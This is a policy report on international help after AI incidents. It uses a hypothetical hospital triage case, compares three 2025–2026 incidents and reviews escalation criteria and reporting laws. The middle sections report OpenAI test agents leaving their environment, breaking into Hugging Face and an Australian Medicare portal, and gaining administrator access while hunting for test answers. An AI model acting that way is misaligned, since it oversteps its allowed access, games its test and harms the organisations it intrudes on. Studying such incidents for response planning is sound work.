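# International assistance after a deployed AI system causes major harm

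## What help after an AI incident would consist of

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes harm or, in a near miss, almost does. Post-incident assistance is the technical, legal or material help that a state or organisation receives once an incident has begun. It might come from another government, the company that trained the model, or specialists sent by an international body. Countries have long helped one another in this way after earthquakes, reactor accidents and outbreaks of disease, but few such arrangements exist for AI. As of December 2026, no international body appears to keep a standing team for AI incidents. Any account of such help therefore has to draw on what little exists, on proposals (some for a new body) and on analogies with older fields.

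International assistance is needed because an AI system can cause harm far from the people who understand it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) describes how an incident in one country can come from a model that was developed by a company in a second country and runs on computers in a third. The paper summarizes discussions among 36 experts from 12 countries at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, in December 2025. The affected state is the country where the harm occurs, and the home state is the country with legal authority over the model's developer.

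### Who controls a deployed model

The developer, host, deployer and users each control part of a deployed AI system. The developer trains the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever has the weights can run and alter the model. The host runs the model on its computers. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank, puts it to use, and the users work with its output. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), one company can fill several of these roles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that the chain from developer to user may include several deployers, working in sequence or in parallel.

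In a hypothetical case, a company in country A builds a triage model, which sorts arriving hospital patients by how urgently they need care. A cloud company in country B runs it, and hospitals in countries C, D and E use it for a total of 2,000 decisions a day. About 1% of those decisions, or 20 a day, are errors that harm a patient. Then the developer issues an update that raises the rate to 3%, or 60 a day. At first, nobody knows that the update has added 40 harmful errors a day.

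| Party in the invented example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (country A) | How it trained and tested the model, and what the update altered | The model itself, including a return to the earlier version |
| Host (country B) | Which version is running, for which customers, and how heavily they use it | Whether the model runs at all |
| Hospitals (C, D and E) | Their patients, their own settings, and what happened to people afterwards | Local settings, and whether to go on using the model |
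| Nurses and doctors | One patient and one recommendation at a time | Whether to follow that recommendation |

No party in the table has all the relevant information. The developer knows about the update and the hospitals know what happened to the patients, but neither knows both. The Future Society observes that confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically prevent them from seeing each other's data. Each can then plausibly claim that the fault began with somebody else.

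More testing in country A would help only up to a point. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which analyzes the EU's AI Act, argues that a company supplying a model cannot fully anticipate the risks that arise once the model is used with particular tools in a particular setting. The argument concerns agents, AI systems that take actions with little supervision, but it also applies here. For example, the patients in country D may be older than those on whom the developer tested its update.

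The fault may also lie closer to the hospital. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes the creator of a model from the integrator, who fits it into a larger product and may control the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's request. An investigator who looked only at the update could miss a mistake by the integrator.

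Deployers also decide what evidence will exist, often without thinking about incidents. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent argued that the deployer bears the main responsibility for privacy because it picks the supplier and the terms, while the companies supplying it know little about the users' purposes. A deployer can choose zero retention, under which the supplier keeps no copy of inputs or outputs. This is a sensible choice for a hospital, but it means that the developer may have no transcripts (records of individual model runs) to examine after an incident.

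### What an affected state can and cannot do alone

Suppose the health ministry of country C wants to deal with the triage problem by itself. It would first have to notice the problem. If the three countries shared the load evenly, and ten hospitals in each used the model, a single hospital would go from about two harmful errors every three days to two a day, an increase that staff might well attribute to chance.

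*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because the signs appear in different organisations along the chain. It cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in the providers' own services. Harm spread thinly across many hospitals is presumably even harder to detect automatically, and some of it will come to light only because patients or their families complain.

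Once the ministry suspects the model, it can order its hospitals to stop using it, which in this example would end the added errors in C. But C must then sort its patients by hand, perhaps with staff who are out of practice, and D and E will keep using the model unless somebody warns them. Hospitals also cannot always switch to another product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how suppliers that bundle a model with tools and deployment software can lock their customers in.

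The ministry cannot find out what went wrong, or get a repaired model back, just by issuing an order. It needs the developer in A and probably some logs in B, and its own courts may have little power over either. It may not know whom to ask, because, according to The Future Society, investigators frequently cannot determine which system was involved in an incident, how it had been modified, or where else it is in use. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, cannot recall every copy.

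A rich country with good specialists might do somewhat better. The best evidence comes from exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks that criminals carried out with a fictional AI model. The officials had no independent way to assess the model and depended on what its developer chose to share, even though in this scenario the developer was a national champion that the government had funded. A small country facing a foreign company would have much less to bargain with. When the second round introduced an open-weight rival with similar abilities, even leverage over the first developer no longer helped. These were simulations, and of misuse rather than a faulty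 update, so they show where officials got stuck but not how a real company would behave.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges a country's readiness by such things as whether its emergency plan covers AI, whether its agencies have arrangements for working together, and whether they have rehearsed an AI scenario since 2024. Country C could be well prepared by all of these measures and still lack the weights, the history of the update and the host's logs.

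Limited evidence also suggests that help across borders would be useful in many sorts of crisis. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated capabilities that governments would need in a set of imagined AI disasters. Joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. But they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they do not hold strongly to the ranking.

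Some deployers will manage without this help. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that large business customers can have real influence over their suppliers. A big hospital chain, for example, might reach the developer's engineers by phone within an hour under its ordinary contract. The case for international assistance is strongest where the customer is small and its government has never dealt with the developer.

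### How assistance differs from reporting

Most of the new law on AI incidents concerns reporting, and Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines. Under the EU's AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report other serious cases. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

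Reporting an incident informs an authority but does not stop the harm. If the triage developer took the full ten days that the EU rule allows to report a death, and did nothing else, the update would cause another 400 harmful errors during that time. The Future Society writes that "reporting is not response" and adds that the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

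Diplomacy has taken a similar direction. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text of a November 2026 statement, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. An argument for mutual help would start from that premise. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that, according to the French president, participants in AI talks in Paris backed independent public assessments of advanced models, accountability for developers, and faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents. Only the alerts bear directly on an incident already under way, and they are a form of reporting, not assistance.

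*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) links incident reporting to assistance. It proposes a procedure that sorts incidents into three groups. The most serious call for international coordination, a middle group calls for shared information or "capacity support", and the rest call for no international response. A report can therefore lead to help, but someone still has to provide it.

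Prevention is easier to distinguish from assistance because it comes before the harm. Law enforcement looks for an offender and needs evidence that will stand up in court. Liability determines who pays, and in most countries the injured person must prove that a particular party was negligent. The Future Society calls this burden nearly insurmountable when harm results from decisions by several parties, all of whom may have been careful. Assistance does not have to wait for any such finding. For example, restoring last month's version of the triage model protects patients whether or not anyone was negligent.

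All these activities depend on the same records, however, and a developer that expects a lawsuit has good reason to say little to visiting engineers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a partial remedy in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which reporting a serious incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. An agreement on assistance would probably need a similar clause to cover what a developer tells the people who come to help.

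### Incident, emergency and crisis

Official definitions of an AI incident differ, mainly on whether to include near misses. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts only events that lead to harm, while the public AI Incident Database also includes alleged harms and near harms. Sidhu and colleagues found that EU, California and New York laws define only narrower categories, such as "serious incident", and not "incident" itself. A broad definition that includes near misses is better for learning, but an incident calls for assistance only once harm has begun.

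The words "emergency" and "crisis" have less settled meanings. An incident can usefully be called an emergency when the harm is severe and continuing, so that people must act before they know the cause. An emergency can be called a crisis when the government's ordinary institutions and procedures cannot cope with it. The triage update is an incident from the first patient it harms. It becomes an emergency when the ministry in C realises that it will harm more patients tomorrow. It would become a crisis if C, D and E all had to switch the model off during an epidemic and could not treat everyone.

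Officials lose time when they have no clear criteria for classifying an incident. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, participants debated what they were facing when they should have been responding. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that industry also lacks clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human control should trigger an emergency response.

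This report covers deliberate misuse when the victims need the same help as after an accident. If a criminal had tampered with the triage update, the hospitals in C would still need someone to find the fault and restore a safe version. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely determine it at the start. They point to the International Health Regulations, the world's rules on disease outbreaks, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The report excludes military systems because a state is unlikely to open a weapons system to foreign engineers, and such help would need quite different rules.

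### The parts of an assistance operation

Older kinds of emergency suggest the following order for an AI operation.

1. Alarm: someone connects scattered harms with one AI system and tells an authority that can act.
2. Request: the affected state asks for help, naming what it needs and what outsiders may do on its territory and in its networks.
3. Team: specialists join the affected state's own staff, on the spot or from a distance.
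4. Evidence: investigators secure the transcripts, the logs and the exact version of the model, and work out what it did and why.
5. Access: the developer and the host let investigators examine the model and its records under agreed limits.
6. Containment: whoever controls the model restricts it, withdraws it, or carries out a rollback, which means replacing the faulty version with an earlier one known to work.
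7. Recovery: the deployers keep their services going by other means, correct what they can of the earlier decisions, and bring a model back only when it is safe.
8. Support: the people harmed, and the organisations that served them, receive medical, financial and practical help.

The steps will overlap. Countries C, D and E, with 40 added errors a day among them, would want containment on the first afternoon, but finding the cause might take weeks, and a hasty rollback could destroy the records needed to find it. People who have never practised together will find it hard to make such choices quickly. In its summary of the Athens Roundtable, The Future Society describes present response capacity as existing only on paper.

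## How three recent AI incidents were handled

Three incidents between December 2025 and September 2026 give some idea of how long it takes to learn what an AI system has done and to get someone to stop it. The chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people. Test agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Only Grok was in public use. OpenAI was running the other models internally, for training and tests, but the organisations affected faced much the same problems as the victims of a deployed system would.

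### The parts of response time

A response may be quick in one respect and very slow in another, so six parts of the response time are worth measuring separately.

- Detection lasts from the start of the harmful activity until somebody notices that something is wrong.
- Attribution lasts until somebody knows which AI system is responsible and who controls it.
- Notification lasts until the news reaches the people who can protect those at risk.
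- Access lasts until investigators can examine the records and, if they need it, the model.
- Diagnosis lasts until they can explain what the system did and why.
- Mitigation lasts until the harm stops.

The parts can overlap or come in a different order. For instance, a developer that discovers its own model's misbehaviour detects the incident and attributes it at the same time, while the victim does neither until the developer gets in touch.

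Delay does the most harm when it comes before mitigation. The hypothetical triage update adds 40 harmful errors a day. Suppose the hospitals take ten days to notice, three to trace the errors to the model and one to reach the developer, which restores the earlier version a day later. The update has then run for 15 days and caused 600 harmful errors. If the developer spends another ten days finding the cause before it restores the earlier version, the total rises to 1,000. The developer still needs to find the cause, because the earlier version might have the same fault, but it can often do so after the model is off.

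### Grok's images of real people

In December 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, found that they could have it digitally undress real people in photographs they uploaded. Grok was soon producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people in them, some of whom were children, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. Detecting the harm and tracing it to a model took no forensic work, because users were requesting the images from a named chatbot. Diagnosis was hardly an obstacle either, so nearly all the difficulty lay in mitigation.

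Just Security reports that major governments responded within days, but in different ways. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain sped up enforcement of its Online Safety Act, and its communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. French authorities widened an existing inquiry and raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries Grok. India demanded reports on compliance. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the sexualised content or face legal action. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, which would help a later investigation but not stop any images. In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

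Of these measures, only the bans in Malaysia and Indonesia directly cut off users' access to Grok. xAI stopped Grok from making sexualised deepfakes only in jurisdictions where they are illegal, so users in some other places could still make them.

This sort of restriction depends on where the user is, and the person in the photograph may be somewhere else. Indonesia's ban does little to protect a woman in Jakarta if a man in a country with no such law uploads her picture. Indonesia would still be an affected state, because she is harmed there, but it would have no authority over him and very little over xAI.

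Just Security concludes that nobody could have stopped Grok without effective coordination between governments, and blames missing infrastructure rather than a lack of political will. This is hard to accept entirely. xAI could have switched the feature off everywhere on the first day, and the United States, as the company's home state, was better placed than any other country to make it do so. American free speech protections complicate content regulation, but the article notes that they do not cover child sexual abuse material. It also concedes that some states will act more aggressively than others partly because they have more political will.

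The case is weak evidence for faster alerts between governments, because regulators could already see the images. Malaysia and Indonesia also did not much need foreign engineers to explain what had gone wrong. They needed leverage over a foreign company, and the most useful assistance would have been an order to the company from the country that had that leverage.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

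In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research prototype OpenAI had never intended to release. Hugging Face was still harmed by a model it had not built and could not inspect or switch off, as a hospital or bank might be.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the intrusion ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face found it without outside help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery only to earlier that week, so detection took between two and five days. By the time of the disclosure, the company had removed the intruder, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials it knew to be affected, brought in forensic specialists and told law enforcement. It did not yet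 know whose model had carried out the intrusion.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they asked Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The connection became clear once the two companies compared their evidence.

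Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion and four from Hugging Face's public announcement. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July and informed Hugging Face the same day. It publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI might have prevented the incident. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents taking the same hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, the company took the compromised internal service offline and removed the agents' credentials, but the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling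 the July alert did not know that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Staff had noticed odd behaviour well before anyone outside OpenAI came to harm, but the company failed to recognise what it meant and to tell the people with the authority to stop it.

Mitigation had to happen at both companies, because Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them running. The agents turned back to OpenAI's network, where by 19 July they had gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI began stopping the tests after an alert that day and blocked them completely on 20 July. It reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, and ended training and use of the main prototype on 25 July. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. The full shutdown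 took nine days after the link to Hugging Face, even though OpenAI held every copy and had no outside customers to consider. No company could have shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

Outside investigators joined in stages. CrowdStrike, a security company, worked with OpenAI from the early days of the response. On 29 July OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, were assessing the models' behaviour. By the same day, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). The full technical report and a separate one from METR and Redwood followed on 26 August. OpenAI had given a rough explanation on 21 July, that the agents were looking for answers to their test, and this was enough to justify shutting the models down. That explanation took a day to produce, while the detailed account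 took more than five weeks.

Hugging Face was more fortunate than most victims would be, because it employs AI specialists and has its own computers. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the company defended itself with a Chinese open-source model after the hosted models it tried first blocked its log analysis. The Chinese model was already available to download, so Hugging Face had foreign assistance in that limited sense.

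Hugging Face had to ask OpenAI for further help. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and requested $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences, as well as publication of the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a detailed account and gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets defenders make fuller use of its models' security skills. Delangue was in a strong position to ask because his company is well known in the industry and many others in it were following the incident, whereas a regional hospital would have found it harder to get the meeting.

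### The Medicare portal

The Medicare incident happened before the one at Hugging Face but came to light after it. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

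Much of the timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Dates below are in Australian time. The breach took place early on 19 June in Australia, but many accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still 18 June in universal time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
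|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has an internal record of the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
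| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

Nobody in Australia had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing billions of earlier training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. If Hugging Face had not caught its intruder in July, OpenAI might never have done the review, and Services Australia might still not know about the intrusion.

OpenAI then took at least 29 days to pass the news on. The company says it was waiting to finish its investigation so that it could send the agencies a full report, and it now accepts that it should have shared its early results, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relies partly on the *Guardian*'s reporting. Wanting to get the facts right justifies some delay, but OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. This was probably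 because Hugging Face had already announced its break-in and was looking for the culprit, while nobody in Canberra knew there was anything to ask about. Meanwhile, the weakness in the portal remained, and someone else could have found it.

OpenAI also chose a poor way to deliver the message. At 2.42 am, it sent a five-paragraph email to Services Australia's public inbox for reporting security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They read the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began testing its claims the following Monday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that Marles said Altman did not mention the matter.

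Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, twelve days after the email arrived. In the meantime, its staff had begun repairs by 14 September, worked on the problem overnight, and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. But the news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the prime minister's office.

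The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found a reason for this. It concluded that the government had good, well-tested procedures for malicious hacking, but that they were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether it was a new kind of problem, so they did not consider the wider questions early. An email about a website flaw can look like routine work for the security team, even when it comes from an AI company reporting that its own agent got in.

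The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach on 24 September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that he also raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman about the late disclosure, and that three other government systems may also have been compromised. The released messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, and the timing of the public warning was partly up to the company.

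More substantial help came after the publicity. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) and promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company also committed money for cyber defences and for a local response task force. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and OpenAI conceded that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

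PM&C called OpenAI's engagement constructive from the first email onward, but found the timing and method of that first disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents within a set time. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this did not create a new duty to report.

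### Who noticed, who could act and who had to ask

Setting the cases side by side shows that the longest delays fell at different stages.

| Part of the response | Grok | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Immediate, because the images were public | Two to five days, by the victim | Up to 54 days, by the developer |
| Attribution | Obvious from the start | Nine days from the start of the intrusion | Known to the developer when it found the breach |
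| Notification | Hardly needed | Same day, once OpenAI made the link | At least 29 days after OpenAI found the breach |
| Access | France raided offices; the European Commission ordered X to keep documents | OpenAI shared evidence with the victim and outside investigators | OpenAI offered a briefing and evidence by email |
| Diagnosis | Little needed | Outline after a day, full report after 37 | Outline in OpenAI's first email |
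| Mitigation | Partial, country by country | Victim's systems by 16 July, last model version on 29 July | Repairs under way by 14 September, 87 days after the breach |

The public was the first to notice the Grok incident, the victim the Hugging Face incident, and the developer the Medicare incident. An arrangement that relied on only one of these groups to raise the alarm would have missed at least one incident or caught it late. Victims may be the least reliable of the three. Hugging Face, an AI company with automated monitoring, took days to notice, and Services Australia, which has a round-the-clock security centre, did not notice at all. A health ministry with two or three computer specialists would be unlikely to do better.

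The developer could always stop the activity at its source, and sometimes only the developer could. A state could ban Grok within its borders, and Hugging Face could defend its own network, but neither could change what the model did elsewhere. The Medicare incident is a partial exception because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access. By September there was probably nothing left to stop, and the urgent work was to repair the portal. Services Australia could do that itself once it knew about the problem, so it had little need of an investigator from abroad but would have benefited considerably from a telephone call in August.

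All the victims relied on the developer's goodwill. People whose photographs ended up in Grok needed xAI to do more than each country's law required, and it did not. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to admit that the agents were its own, and OpenAI did so quickly. Australia needed OpenAI to tell it about an incident it had no other way of discovering, and OpenAI was late in doing so. Because OpenAI was prompt in July but slow in August, a victim could not have relied on its reputation.

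AI companies also tend to be more helpful to countries with bargaining power. The Straits Times notes that Australia's land and renewable energy make it attractive for AI data centres, which may partly explain why OpenAI so readily offered money and sent a senior executive. PM&C advised the government to gain more leverage over AI companies by encouraging them to set up research and safety work in Australia, an approach few small countries could take.

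Three cases are too few to establish typical delays, and they are not a random sample. They came to light because the harm was visible or a company disclosed it, and OpenAI wrote much of the record of its own two incidents. None of the three caused mass casualties, required a foreign team to work in a disaster area, or forced a hospital to sort patients by hand because a model had been withdrawn. OpenAI could shut down its prototype without cutting off any customers. The cases therefore offer better evidence about alarms, attribution and the developer's cooperation than about the later, more physical parts of an assistance operation.

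It is also uncertain whether a deadlier incident would be handled faster. At 40 harmful errors a day, the 29 days that OpenAI took to write to Services Australia would have meant 1,160 errors, and the day and a half that the message sat in the inbox would have meant another 60. A developer would presumably telephone if it knew its model was injuring patients, but the developer of the triage model has no access to its customers' records and might see no sign of injury until a hospital called.

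## Raising the alarm and asking for foreign help

Before a government asks for foreign help, someone has to decide that the incident is more than a local fault. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball et al., 2026) sets out eight criteria for that decision, which an assessor works through in order. The result is "escalate" if the incident needs an international response, "alert" if it needs shared information or capacity support, or "discard" if it needs neither.

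### The eight criteria

| Criterion | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Discard if AI played no part. If this is unclear, keep the case open and look for evidence |
| 2. Scope | Discard if the rules exclude the field in question, such as defence. The proposal excludes none |
| 3. Immediate danger | Escalate at once if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down |
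| 4. Pattern | Combine the incident with recent ones that share its cause, and assess them as one |
| 5. Severity | Escalate if any recognised type of harm reaches level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale |
| 6. Spread | Escalate if two or more countries have confirmed harm, or if harm is spreading across borders and is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain it. Alert if it is spreading across borders but neither condition holds |
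| 7. Irreversible harm | Escalate if permanent damage in one country has consequences in others |
| 8. Near miss | Alert if the harm would have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers or countries |

The hypothetical triage update, which adds 40 harmful errors a day across countries C, D and E, would escalate easily. The health ministry in C suspects the model but has no proof, so it keeps the case open under the first criterion. The developer in A can still shut the model down, so there is no immediate danger under the third. One badly sorted patient might count only as level 3, "substantial" harm, but the errors share a technical cause, and the proposal combines such incidents when they occur within about 30 days of each other. It allows about 60 days for similar uses or users and 90 for similar behaviour in different models, because those links take longer to notice.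 In 30 days the update adds 1,200 harmful errors, which together would very probably reach level 4 or 5.

If the assessor rated the harm lower, the incident would still escalate under the sixth criterion once both C and D had confirmed injuries. It would escalate even if only C had noticed anything, because the harm is accumulating through a model that several countries share, and someone in A has to act to contain it.

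Read literally, however, the criteria would also have required escalation before the update, when the model was already harming 20 patients a day, or 600 in 30 days, across three countries. The hospitals may have accepted this rate because staff make more mistakes when they sort patients by hand. The ministry needs an alarm when the number of patients harmed each day rises from 20 to 60, and the proposal has no rule for that.

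The sixth criterion includes the question that matters most for assistance, which is whether the affected country has enough capacity to respond. But the written decision rules don't use the answer, so a poor country and a rich one with the same incident get the same result.

Gomez and colleagues measure irreversible harm with a quantity D, the fraction of the change from the earlier state that nobody can undo. D runs from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). Responders rarely know D at the start, so they use the highest value that the first reports allow and revise it later. If C's early reports do not show whether any of the injured patients will recover, the provisional value is 1. If a review of medical records then finds that a quarter of the harm is permanent, D falls to 0.25. The reasoning, which comes from environmental economics, is that it is worth keeping options open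 when damage may be permanent and the facts are still uncertain. For example, a ministry that classes the incident as minor on the first day may lose its chance to act.

### Ten test cases and four blind spots

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Five escalated:

- state-sponsored spying that used the coding tool Claude Code
- the Grok images
- psychological harm to chatbot users
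- an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence
- a related effort to plant disinformation where AI companies would collect it as training data

Two of the five incidents produced alerts. In one, security researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The other three incidents were discarded. One was an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a role, and another involved military targeting systems. The third was a school shooting in Canada, before which OpenAI allegedly did not pass on violent conversations that its systems had flagged.

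Some of these results fit the rules poorly. The proposal excludes no field, yet the assessors discarded the military case as out of scope, even though they estimated its severity at the highest level. The paper also gives two explanations for the Grok result. In one passage, the combined harm crosses the severity threshold, but in another, no single type of harm reaches level 4 and the case escalates only because it crossed borders. The severity scale probably caused this inconsistency, because it suits deaths and financial losses much better than humiliation or distress and makes no adjustment when the victims are children. The same team wrote the criteria and applied them to only ten cases, so the test is more useful for finding such problems than for measuring how often the criteria would be right.

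The exercise also exposed weaknesses in existing law. Gomez and Machado's plain-language summary, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, lists three design patterns that could cause authorities to miss incidents, and Gomez and colleagues add a fourth elsewhere.

- Some rules apply only after confirmed harm. A developer whose weights have been stolen knows about the theft but may never learn who suffered from it.
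- Some rules consider incidents one at a time, so that thousands of small harms never add up to a reportable one.
- Some thresholds use legal language that responders cannot apply under time pressure. An engineer on call at night is in no position to decide whether a model has infringed obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The remedy is to agree on measurable substitutes in advance.
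- Some rules treat a continuing condition as if it were a single event. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of such problems as psychosis or mania. No particular day starts that incident, so an authority would need a baseline and a rule for how large a rise should raise the alarm.

All four remedies depend on data, but for most types of incident, almost no one except developers can see the early signs, and developers have the least incentive to report them. Gomez and colleagues cite this as a reason to make reporting compulsory.

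### Who must report, and to whom

The existing duties differ in what triggers them and who receives the report.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The authority of the EU country where the incident occurred |
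| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, leading to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |
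| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The US federal government appears to have no general counterpart to these laws. It has relied mostly on voluntary agreements, such as those under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but a testing agreement does not by itself ensure that a foreign hospital is warned.

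EU law comes closest to a duty to inform a foreign affected state. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. If C were in the EU and A were not, the company supplying the system would have to report a death in C to C's authority. If the software counted as a medical device, the EU's separate device rules would govern most such reports instead. But if the first death occurred in D, outside the EU, the Act would not require the company to tell C, even though C's hospitals were using the same update.

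Neither California nor New York requires a report to another country. SB 53's 24-hour rule refers only to an appropriate authority. A developer might decide that this means a foreign health ministry, but the law does not require that reading. The law also covers only a narrow set of incidents. An ordinary error that kills patients is not theft, loss of control or deception, so the triage update would probably fall outside SB 53. The Medicare breach would probably fall outside it too, because it injured nobody, unless the agent's behaviour counted as deceiving its developer.

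The two jurisdictions also require different levels of certainty about the AI system's role. In California, the system must have materially contributed to the harm. Under the EU's code, a reasonably likely connection is enough, or a suspected one if someone died. The European standard is better for raising an alarm, because an investigation may take weeks to establish the cause and other hospitals need the warning before then.

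None of these rules appears to require the developer or its home state to inform an affected state outside the EU, so that state has to rely on one of them volunteering the information.

### How health and nuclear alerts work

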